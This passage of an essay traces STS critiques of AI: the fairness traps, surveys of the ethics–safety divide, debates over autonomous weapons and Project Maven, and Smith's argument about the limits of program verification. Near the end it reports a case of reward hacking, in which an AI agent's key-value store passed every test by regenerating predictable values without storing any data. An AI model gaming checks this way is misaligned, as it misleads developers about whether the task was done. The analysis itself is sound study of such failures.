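| Rated high risk by the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Rated high risk but released by the judge | 3 | 12 |
| Detained | 27 | 18 |

The tool rates 30% of each group as high risk, as its developer promised, but Black defendants are one and a half times as likely to go to jail. Improving the tool's mathematics would not help. To avoid the trap, the developer has to find out how judges use the ratings, for instance by running a pilot study, and make promises about detention instead of ratings.

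The dispute over COMPAS illustrates the formalism trap. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, while the company behind the program replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. In general, a tool cannot meet both standards if the groups differ in how often the predicted event happens. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group would miss their hearings, and 20 out of 100 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who would miss their hearings, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would have appeared. In the second it flags 20 people, eight of them wrongly, which is 10% of those who would have appeared.

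Mathematicians proved without help from STS that such conflicts exist. But the proof does not show which kind of equality matters more. Selbst and colleagues thought this depends on the setting, since a false positive at a bail hearing may keep someone in jail, while one in screening job applications only leads to an extra interview.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" recommended considering the traps it described in reverse order, so that developers would first ask whether to build anything. To have fewer people in jail before trial, for example, a court could release anyone charged with a non-violent crime by default, without building a tool.

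### From questions to checklists

Selbst and colleagues also wanted developers to write down what their code is for and where it should not be used, and they pointed to several new kinds of document for doing so. A datasheet records how a dataset was collected, and a model card describes a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. Friedman and the linguist Emily Bender proposed "data statements", which describe whose language a dataset contains. AI Now published a framework for impact assessments, in which public agencies examine an automated system before using it.

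These documents are useful. A model card for the bail tool could warn a court that the guarantee covers ratings but not detention, and an outside auditor could check the claim. A court clerk could act on that warning more easily than on Suchman's theory of human action.

The conversion also left out some of the critics' questions. They had asked what AI researchers meant by "knowledge" or "planning", and whether those words fitted what people do. A form with boxes for intended use and error rates has no obvious place for such questions. The question of whether to build a system at all can also be left out. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the five traps into questions for software developers. It defines the solutionism trap correctly but then asks which values "might take a back seat if this technology is implemented". A developer could answer that thoroughly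 without considering a solution that needs no software.

Another problem is that these documents resemble the expense files Suchman studied at PARC, which clerks assembled to satisfy an auditor. A team that has to complete a model card may do the difficult work the form is supposed to record, or it may write what it thinks will satisfy the reader.

Some researchers have kept more of the original approach. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, studied the specifications in one public tender for a program that recommends jobs to unemployed people. They argue that abstraction is unavoidable, because a caseworker and a data scientist could not work together if each had to know everything the other knew. The choice of which details to leave out is therefore important. For example, if the program shows someone fewer suitable jobs, that person needs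 a way to complain, a caseworker with time to deal with the complaint, and a law that supports them.

The critics' interest in language also survives in AI ethics. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that words such as "agent", "alignment" and "hallucination" combine a narrow technical definition with a broader everyday meaning. The paper appeared at FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference, almost thirty years after Agre made nearly the same argument about "planning".

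### Is AI a thing?

Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, objects that AI's promoters and many of its critics treat AI as a single thing. People argue fiercely about whether it is useful, biased or dangerous, but hardly anyone disputes this assumption. Suchman thinks the assumption helps attract investment in the techniques called AI. A critic who warns that AI is taking over the courts may reinforce the idea that AI is one thing with powers of its own. Suchman accepts that the techniques exist, but wants critics to examine where particular ones are used, what they do, and whose interests they serve.

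In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) make a related complaint that influential technology commentators hide people's role in developing AI by describing it as acting by itself.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and produce text. Bender says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and the shared name creates the false impression of one flexible learner.

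This is right about face matching and protein folding, but it describes current language models badly. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form, without a separate system for each task. "AI" may not be a single thing, but a particular model has a developer, a release date and abilities that anyone with access can test.

Governments can often regulate without treating AI as a thing. American law on employment discrimination covers any test an employer uses to select staff. Under a federal guideline, regulators suspect discrimination if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The employer must then show that the test is relevant to the job, and can still lose if a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. A court doesn't have to decide whether the test was AI. A rule about hiring also directs attention to the employer, as Suchman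 would want.

This approach works less well for a model that people can use for almost anything, because its developer may need to test it before anyone has chosen a use. The European Union's AI Act attaches many duties to particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but also regulates general-purpose models directly, with stricter rules for those considered most capable. Lawmakers could follow Suchman's advice and still write rules for such models, as long as they named the models and the companies responsible instead of relying on a vague idea of AI.

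Researchers can also avoid the habit, as De Troya and colleagues did by studying a single tender. This is harder for those who study public debate, because the public argues about "AI". In *The Shape-Shifter*, Gobbo, Marres and colleagues use physical prototypes and STS methods to help people map controversies over AI and society. A sociologist can study what people say about AI without assuming that it is one thing, so Suchman's objection applies to such a project only if the participants never ask which systems they are arguing about.

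### How separate are ethics and safety now?

AI ethics is still largely separate from AI safety, the field that now includes most research on alignment and AI risk. Two recent studies measured the separation, one by looking at who works with whom and the other at what papers discuss.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report that 83.1% of collaborations in the papers they studied were between authors from the same camp, either safety or ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and examined who had written papers together.

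That figure probably exaggerates the divide. Co-authors both get their paper's keywords, so collaborating makes them more likely to get the same label. Also, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers used keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. The figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the labels at random, so most of this reliance on a few people has little to do with ethics and safety. Their better evidence of a divide is that chains of up to five collaborations connected only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

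Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers, 1,775 on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences, and the safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

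| Relation to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement: little discussion of the other field | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence: the two fields' concerns side by side, without real debate | 72 |
| Bridging: substantial discussion and a shared framework | 59 |
| Confrontation: rejection of the other field's position | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves. At first, agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. The exact counts of the rare categories are therefore uncertain, but moderate errors would not change the finding that most papers hardly discuss the other field.

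It is less clear that this is a problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show whether a lack of engagement is deliberate. For example, a paper on making image recognition more reliable may have no reason to discuss AI ethics. The study would be more informative if it compared the scores for ethics and safety with those for two other neighbouring fields.

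Open hostility was rare and came mostly from ethics researchers, who wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. The two fields engaged with each other most often on questions of values. Papers that connected the fields tended to use safety methods to address ethical questions, such as whose values a model should follow, while confrontational papers expressed doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into one target. The study left out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where many of the angrier arguments take place.

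### Does AI risk distract from present harms?

The best-known objection from AI ethics is the distraction argument. As Roytburg and Miller summarise it, concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised people, and so delays justice for them. Some of the confrontational papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study add that fears of losing control assume abilities that many deployed systems lack. That was a reasonable point about many products a few years ago, and a hiring program that does not work can still keep someone from getting a job. The point is much weaker for today's most capable models.

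The argument that AI risk distracts from present harms assumes that work on the two competes for the same resources, and that any resources AI risk gave up would go to present harms. Both assumptions are doubtful when the resource is money. Many donors to AI-risk research want to prevent human extinction, and if that research had not existed, they would probably have funded work on pandemics or nuclear weapons rather than on present harms such as unfair bail hearings.

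The claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms is easier to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle the matter for legislators, who have time for only a few bills. The claim is strongest for legislators, and anyone who makes it should be able to name a measure against present harms that was set aside for one about catastrophe.

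Even when resources are limited, whether present harms should come first depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the research would reduce the danger. Calling the danger speculative gives no estimate of either, so the argument does not show that present harms should always come first.

Safety researchers have their own complaint, that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Agre's colleagues had made a similar complaint when they asked for his alternative and expected a program. Datasheets and audits partly address this complaint, which helps explain why they spread faster than the critics' questions about what AI is.

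Researchers in the two fields also want some of the same things. An outside auditor with access to a company's models could look for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. Seven of the 26 ethics papers that confronted AI safety discussed public oversight and the power to enforce it, as did 13 of the 38 safety papers aimed at bridging the divide.

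## What have the original critics said about autonomous weapons and AI risk since?

The critics who returned to AI after 2000 disagreed about what was dangerous. Suchman wrote about weapons. Winograd, Parnas, Smith and Collins mostly warned against trusting machines too much, and Edwards helped lead a university programme on human extinction. Forsythe died in 1997 and Agre left academia in the late 2000s, so neither took part.

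### Can a machine recognise a civilian?

Suchman belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that wants limits on military robots. In April 2016 she addressed a United Nations meeting in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, meaning robotic weapons that select and attack human targets without further intervention once somebody has activated them. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argued for a ban in roughly these steps:

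1. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and to spare combatants who are wounded or surrendering.
2. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition rule. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a protocol of 1977 defines a civilian roughly as anyone who is not a combatant.
3. Soldiers can still obey the law, because they can judge what is going on around them. Armies call this "situational awareness".
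4. A machine can act only on conditions that its designers have specified without ambiguity.
5. Nobody can specify such conditions for a modern war, where many fighters wear no uniform and opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.
6. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot comply with the law, and states should prohibit them.

The third step extends Suchman's earlier point about PARC's accounting clerks to soldiers, who also follow rules that do not specify what they should do.

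The fourth step is the weakest, because an image classifier learns from labelled examples and its designers do not write down the conditions it ends up using. Suchman answered in a footnote that learning programs still need data in a specified format, which is true but does not show how well they can recognise anything. She also saw no evidence of progress towards situational awareness. That was fair in 2016, but it is much harder to maintain now that models can describe an unfamiliar scene and explain what is odd about it.

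CNAS, a Washington think tank, told the same meeting in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it made little sense to ban weapons because of the current state of technology. Suchman replied that the burden of proof lay with the weapons' supporters. She also brought back two arguments from the 1980s that better technology does not remove. Nobody can test such a weapon in the war it is meant for, and faster weapons leave people less time to judge, in this case whether a target is lawful.

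In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey the rules of war better than soldiers do, so their argument doesn't depend on predicting how well the technology will work.

### The "ISIS pickup truck"

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video, because its drones recorded far more than people could watch. Suchman notes in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that people labelled 150,000 images by hand to train the first version, which recognised 38 classes of object. The Pentagon did not publish the list of classes, but the label "ISIS pickup truck" reached the press.

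A pickup truck is easy to recognise but, as Suchman told students in March 2026, its connection with ISIS is not visible in the truck itself. A classifier trained on trucks labelled as connected with ISIS relies on whatever visible features those trucks had in common, such as their colour, the roads they used or the men standing in the back.

Suppose fighters in a district use ten pickup trucks and everybody else uses 1,000. A classifier that spots nine of the fighters' trucks and wrongly flags only 5% of the others will flag 59 trucks, 50 of them wrongly. A better classifier would make fewer errors, but Suchman's objection would remain, because the calculation assumes that somebody knows which ten trucks the fighters use. Even a classifier that reproduced every label could be wrong about the trucks, because the people who labelled the images may have been guessing from much the same video,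 and a truck that carried fighters on Monday may carry vegetables on Tuesday.

Suchman therefore separates two meanings of precision, because a missile can hit exactly what someone aimed it at even if they aimed it at the wrong person. She cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on 3,341 people killed by American drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Only 52 were positively identified as high-value targets, while 724 were listed as children or civilians and the remaining 2,565 as "other". The figures show how little anyone could say about most of the people killed, but many in the "other" group may have been ordinary fighters, so it would be wrong to conclude that nearly all the victims were innocent.

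But people chose those targets, and supporters of automation draw the opposite conclusion from such mistakes. Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. In that study, misidentification caused half of the strikes on people or places that should have been spared. Humans had made all of those errors, so Work called it a "moral imperative" to find out whether AI would make fewer.

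Suchman's best evidence against him is a NATO airstrike near Kunduz in 2009. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank, and a crowd gathered around them. A German colonel was watching grainy video sent by a bomber. When the bomber left to refuel, he could get more aircraft only by reporting an imminent threat to troops on the ground. He reported one, although no troops were there. The pilots who arrived questioned the order several times, and the controller told them that everybody below was hostile. Their bombs killed more than 100 people, most of them probably civilians.

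A sharper camera at Kunduz would not have corrected the colonel's report. The pilots' doubts were the last chance to stop the attack, but a senior officer overruled them. An autonomous weapon would have had no pilots to raise doubts, though one that refused to fire without evidence of troops in danger would have done better than the colonel. The case supports Suchman's view that more data will not fix bad targeting, but it does not show that human judgement is safer.

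*Imaginaries of omniscience* also uses Edwards's idea of the "closed world", the Cold War dream of a globe that computers could watch and control. Suchman finds the same dream in current plans to link every American sensor to every weapon. Military planners describe fighting as a loop in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. She objects that they treat the enemy as something that exists outside the loop for sensors to find. If a strike kills a man's family and he joins an armed group, the military will next detect him as if he had always been a threat. She supports this with case studies, but does not measure how often strikes create more enemies than they remove.

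Suchman proposes a correspondingly broad remedy, with investment in diplomacy and a gradual demilitarisation of American policy. In *l/legal War* (Suchman 2025), she returns to her UN testimony to look beyond arms control. A delegate seeking a treaty on one class of weapon could use the 2016 briefing more easily than these proposals.

### Research money, Iran and Anthropic

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Defense Department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023. They found that calls for "basic" research often enlisted academics in plans for fighting wars. They also found a pattern in the calls that they named "one small problem". The Department would praise the progress of some military technology, then cite a remaining difficulty as the reason for more funding.

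Widder and colleagues describe the enlistment as mutual, since the Defense Department also adopts AI researchers' interests when it decides which battlefield problems to pose. Agre remembered AI funding at MIT working in a similar way. Gururaja himself had a grant from the department while working on the study, which suggests that researchers who take the money can still dissent.

Suchman gave her March 2026 lecture a few days into a widening war with Iran. UT Austin School of Information's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026) reports that she discussed the bombing of an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 175 people, most of them young girls. The building had housed an Iranian military facility more than ten years earlier. In April, investigators were still examining whether American forces had bombed the school and whether AI had helped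 to select it. If someone did rely on an old record, the bomb may have landed exactly where they intended, and Suchman distrusts that kind of precision.

She also discussed a dispute between the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's guidelines ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that companies could not decide how the military would use their technology, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the German think tank cep, predicts similar conflicts elsewhere because armed forces treat accountability as a liability in operations.

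Anthropic's founders came from the community that worries about AI risk. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the rule on autonomous weapons mainly by saying that current models were not reliable enough, an argument much like CPSR's in 1985. He also allowed that such weapons might one day be needed.

Suchman would want a stricter rule. Anthropic's two exclusions would not cover a program that recommends targets for an officer to approve, because it is not a fully autonomous weapon, but the label "ISIS pickup truck" would be just as doubtful. *Kill Chain*, published in the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy, complains that after the Minab bombing everyone asked whether Claude had chosen the school and hardly anyone asked about Maven, the system used for the targeting. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against the company's work on Maven. Google let the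 contract lapse, but other companies took over the work.

### One ban, several reasons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Suchman's committee, has asked for a treaty since 2013. Human Rights Watch (2016), one of its leaders, argued for banning autonomous weapons before armies had them. Article 36, another member, argued in its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016) that anyone who accepts the widely shared view that people must control weapons has already accepted a ban on weapons that nobody controls.

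AI-risk groups also opposed autonomous weapons. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on existential risk, published an open letter against them that thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. The letter warned that an arms race would make such weapons cheap and plentiful, and that they would then reach terrorists and dictators. The institute was mostly worried about weapons that worked as their makers promised, whereas Suchman was worried that they wouldn't. The table shows how improvements in the weapons would affect each reason for opposing them.

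| Reason for a ban | Who gives it | Effect of more capable weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot tell civilians from combatants | Suchman | Weakens the reason |
| People must keep control of decisions to kill | Article 36; Shany and Shereshevsky | Leaves it unchanged |
| Cheap, effective weapons will spread and make mass killing easier | Future of Life Institute | Strengthens it |

A coalition can campaign despite such differences, but they matter when states negotiate exceptions. Suchman's argument about civilians is least persuasive for a weapon that attacks only tanks on a front line. Her essay *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* mentions Ukrainian drones that by October 2023 could identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object without an operator. The institute has more reason than Suchman does to oppose these drones, because someone could adapt them to hunt people.

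Suchman has moved some way towards the institute's concern. *Terminators* (2025), an interview with her in The Signal, reports in its introduction that she sees the weapons now in use as early prototypes in a new arms race, and thinks later ones might outgun even the best-trained soldiers. She objects that the weapons will shoot whatever their makers have trained them to shoot, which is a problem in a crowded street even if they work very well.

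The campaign has won a good deal of support but no ban. In 2021 Suchman counted about 30 countries in favour of one, with the United States opposed. By 2025, according to The Signal, China wanted a treaty against using the weapons but was increasing its own production.

This cooperation did not require agreement about AI risk, because the 2015 letter's argument did not depend on machines having goals of their own. In an interview in *AI and National Security* (Hendrix 2021), the interviewer asked Suchman about Nick Bostrom's idea that the first country to build a superintelligence would be unbeatable. She answered that AI was really data analysis, and that many people in the field doubted it would ever exceed human abilities. This was a fair report of opinion in 2021 but is now out of date, and her answer did not address what such a machine would do.

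### Winograd and the river

Winograd addressed the subject more directly in an October 2025 talk, *What's up with AI* (Winograd, 2025). He complained that the argument between AI's "boosters" and "doomers" diverts attention from problems that people already face. His list of problems included inequality, surveillance, lost trust in information, chatbots that replace human company, and violence that feels impersonal because a machine carries it out. He connected autonomous weapons with SDI, CPSR and Parnas.

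He also criticised alignment, which he said depends on a "naïve assumption" that people share general values and can put them into words. In his view, caring for a child or a friend is something people keep working out as they do it, with no best solution for a machine to calculate. He preferred "guardrails" that prevent particular kinds of response. His criticism is a strong objection to any attempt to write down human values once and for all, but a weaker one to training a model on people's judgements of particular cases. Developers do much of their alignment work this second way, although someone still has to choose the people who make the judgements.

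Yet Winograd's slides repeatedly quote the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The slides don't state his opinion of the call, but their order suggests one. He compares AI to a river and offers three choices: get out of the water, dam the river or go with the flow. After quoting the call, he turns to ways of "getting downstream and avoiding the rocks", namely regulation, alignment and a better understanding of the background. He therefore seems to have seen the prohibition as a dam, worth showing to the audience, but to have put his own hopes in steering. The slides are not enough evidence to count him as a supporter of the call.

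Winograd's interview in The Almanac, a local newspaper, fits this reading. He says that what machines take over depends on what people let them take over, and that machines "don't have armies". He sees the big threat as a "hollowing out of humanness", in which people become like machines because they are used to dealing with them. He also expects serious social unrest within a couple of decades. He thinks political and economic choices will determine whether AI brings prosperity or unemployment.

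Winograd's own slides on weapons show that armies use machines, even if machines have no armies of their own. His remark also depends on people remaining free to take tasks back from machines. CPSR had warned in the 1980s that faster weapons could take away that freedom.

### Trusting machines too much

Parnas, Smith and Collins all published on this danger shortly before language models became famous. In "The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence" (2017), Parnas set aside whether machines could think and repeated his old complaint about expert systems, that nobody can predict when they will fail. The complaint applies at least as well to neural networks.

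Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation, and computers already excel at it. Judgement requires a commitment to the world being one way and not another, so that it matters to the judge whether she is right. Smith feared that people would use reckoning machines where they needed judgement. He also feared that reckoning would impress people so much that they would expect nothing more from one another. This second fear is close to what Winograd means by hollowing out.

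In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that the danger was people surrendering to stupid computers, rather than a superintelligent machine. People repair computers' mistakes so habitually that they may stop noticing the mistakes, and then blame themselves when something goes wrong. He has since become more impressed by what language models can learn.

All three, like CPSR, expected harm from machines that are less able than they look. The AI-risk writers fear very able machines, and both sides could be right about different machines, or about the same machine at different tasks. The surrender that Collins described would also make the danger from able machines worse, because an office that no longer checks its software for mistakes is unlikely to notice when the software is competently pursuing the wrong objective.

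### Catastrophe without a machine that wants anything

David Chapman, who wrote the game-playing program Pengi with Agre's help, came closer to the AI-risk writers than any of these three. In his online book *Better without AI* (2023), he takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously but denies that it requires superintelligence, a mind or a machine with its own goals. He thinks people should fear the power that AI systems can draw on, much of which already exists in computer networks, personal data and social media. His main example is the systems that choose what people see online, which were built to sell advertising. He blames them for damaging politics without supposing they intended to.

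Chapman therefore recommends reducing the power within an AI system's reach, for instance by fixing computer security and collecting less data about people. This would also leave fewer resources for the kind of agent Omohundro described to acquire. People can start on this work without first agreeing whether a machine has goals. It helps less with a system that already has wide access because it is useful, since its owners need to know whether it would resist losing that access.

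### Edwards and human extinction

Paul Edwards, one of the nine original critics, is the clearest exception to the separation between the two sides. Stanford University's profile page, *Paul Edwards*, lists him as director of its Program in Science, Technology and Society and co-director of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative with Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine. The initiative's conference programme, *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* (2023), gives him the same title.

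The initiative grew out of a course. Edwards had just accepted his job at Stanford and was still in Michigan when Luby, whom he had never met, wrote to ask if he wanted to teach a class on preventing human extinction, and he said yes at once. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), the class covered climate change, nuclear war, plague and uncontrollable AI, and had about 100 students in its second year.

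The initiative began in May 2020 as an alliance of the STS programme, two other Stanford centres and local members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It planned to connect its teaching with a new concentration on catastrophic risks in the STS major. According to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, by June 2022 it had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was also a leading funder of AI-risk research. SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that later became independent, was named after the initiative.

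Edwards's work on extinction has had little to do with machines that pursue goals. He told The Stanford Daily that he had spent 30 years on climate change, and before that had mainly studied the role of computers in nuclear war. In *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, written with Undheim and others, he describes his paper for the 2023 conference, which asked whether climate change is ungovernable. AI appears in that paper as something that helps spread climate denial.

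The organisers did examine the field critically. Dan Zimmer, who edited the proceedings with Edwards and Trond Arne Undheim, traced current worries about AI to a small group of futurists in the 1990s and said that critics found the field's philosophical basis narrow. He warned that plans to save humanity can become excuses for sacrificing some people, and that people easily mistake the end of their own way of life for the end of the world. *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards, 2023) presents the papers as a way to bring more disciplines into the study of existential risk.

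The organisers' account of the conference mentions AI's biased predictions, its military uses, recipes for toxins and the difficulty of knowing whom to believe, but no debate about whether a capable machine would resist control. Edwards had come to share institutions, students and funders with the AI-risk writers, but he reached the subject of extinction through nuclear weapons, as CPSR had.

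## Did the critiques anticipate alignment problems?

A critic anticipated an alignment problem only if they identified the same cause of failure. Many sentences in the older critiques sound like warnings about alignment, but a general warning that machines may not do what people want fits almost any failure. Suppose one engineer predicts that a bridge will fall because its steel will rust, and another predicts that the river will wash away its foundations. If the river does wash them away, only the second engineer anticipated the collapse, and only her warning would have told anyone what to repair.

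The best candidate for a critique that anticipated alignment problems is the argument in Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a Budapest symposium on accidental nuclear war.

### A moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the new American missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the certainty of the warning as 99.9%. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. Smith credits the common sense of the people who assessed the threat, who knew that Khrushchev was in New York, but Wright mentions reports of panic, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on the runways. Engineers had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

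Smith argued that a mathematical proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the alarm, for a reason unrelated to the program's size.

Before writing a program, designers decide which features of the world it will deal with and ignore the rest. Smith called the result a model. For example, some traffic lights rely on a model in which vehicles contain enough iron to trigger a metal detector under the road. Bicycles don't, so cyclists can have trouble getting a green light. A model that left nothing out would be too complicated to use. But the program acts in the world, including the parts that its model omits.

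A proof of correctness compares a program with its specification, and designers write both in the terms of the model. The proof therefore connects the program to the model but doesn't show whether the model fits the world. Smith thought nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so their specification would probably have omitted it too, and a program proved correct could still have raised the alarm. Simulations have the same limitation, because people build them from models.

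The specification can also fail to express what its authors want, even in pure arithmetic. Smith imagined a program that splits a number C into two factors, with this specification:

Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

A programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until it finds two whose product is the input, then proves that the program meets the specification. She enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. She adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, but −1 and −14 would still satisfy the new specification. For a refrigerator, the list of missing conditions has no obvious end. A buyer might specify its temperature, volume and price, and forget to say that it must not fling projectiles when someone opens the door.

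Smith also asked, without answering, whose intention a correct program should satisfy. In Smith's example, the people want peace, and the president thinks peace requires a strong defence. The Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, the weapons' designers ask for a system to monitor radar, and eventually a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do what the technician intended without bringing anyone closer to peace.

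### Two objections and a reply

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) objected that Smith had generalised from one kind of program. A model aeroplane in a wind tunnel is only roughly like the real one, but someone who counts five eggs in a basket, ignoring their colour and weight, has described their number exactly. A program that finds the largest number dividing two others can therefore have exactly the right specification, and a programmer can prove that it will work unless the hardware fails.

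Ladkin also presented Smith with a dilemma, adapted from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. If people know the world only through models, they can never tell whether a model fits it. If they can compare the two, they must have some other access to the world, and could sometimes describe it directly in the specification. Smith has a good answer, because the designers at Thule had access to the moon, which they could see on any clear night, but failed to think of it in time.

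Ladkin conceded that requirements are "the logical weak point", and that people may be unable to establish precisely whether a missile-warning system or a drug dispenser does what its users intend. His objection therefore limits Smith's claim to programs that deal with untidy parts of the world, a category that includes most uses of AI.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that verification fails even earlier. According to Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer held that a computer is a physical object, so people can learn what it will do only from experience and never by proof alone. Smith had acknowledged this gap between a program and the machine that runs it, noting that hardware sometimes fails, but he set it aside to concentrate on models. Barwise replied that all applied mathematics has such a gap, and that mathematical models of computers are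 unusually good. He worried more about Smith's gap between a model and the world, since he thought a computer's users were harder to model than the solar system.

Hähnle's *Program and Code* also answers Fetzer, using a short Java procedure that adds one to a number. Given 2,147,483,647, the largest whole number that Java's standard format can hold, the procedure returns −2,147,483,648. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the procedure is for. Hähnle's conclusion supports Smith more than Fetzer. Hähnle holds that a proof is as certain as any mathematics once someone has chosen the context, but that the choice is open to dispute.

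The verification debate eventually reached writing on the control of AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Fetzer's verdict that completely reliable verification is "not even a theoretical possibility".

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software safety for nearly 40 years, provides the best reply to Ladkin. In a column in Communications of the ACM, she writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined happened because programmers wrongly implemented complete and safe requirements. One of her examples is guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Her count probably overstates the case, because almost any programming error can be described as a missing requirement. But even if flawed requirements caused a much smaller share of accidents, the programs Ladkin can prove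 correct would not be the ones that cause most of the harm.

### The same gap in a trained system

Developers train an AI system by choosing a rule for scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system until it scores well, rather than by writing out the behaviour step by step. The scoring rule takes the place of Smith's specification, and the training tasks take the place of his model. A high score shows that the system does well by that rule on those tasks, but not that the rule expresses what the developers want or that the tasks resemble the world.

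*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes these two gaps in the work of AI agents that write software. It cites Smith (almost certainly Brian Cantwell Smith) for the point that a proof within a model cannot show that the model fits the world.

In Krentsel and colleagues' main example, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a kind of database that saves each piece of data under a name and retrieves it by that name. The agent's version passed every correctness test and handled about six times as much traffic, but it wasn't storing the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them on request. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to specify that the program must store the data.

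The table puts this case and the false alarm at Thule into Smith's terms, with some simplification.

| | Thule, 1960 | Key-value store, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Warn of a real attack | Keep whatever data customers supply |
| Specification | Report large objects coming over the horizon | Return the right values, as fast as possible |
| Model | A sky in which such objects are missiles | Customers whose data follow a pattern |
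| World | The moon also rises | Customers may store anything |

The cause is the same in both cases, so Smith did anticipate this kind of failure. His factoring program is even closer to the modern case than the radar example, since it searches for anything that fits the specification and finds an answer nobody wanted. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system gets a better score by exploiting something the scoring left out.

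But Smith did not discuss the effect of a more powerful search. Suppose one program in 10,000 gets a very high score by cheating. A programmer who tries three designs will almost never find one. An agent that tries 50,000 will find about five, and will keep one of them because it beats every program that really stores the data. A flawed specification therefore becomes more dangerous as the search improves, a problem that the radar at Thule did not have.

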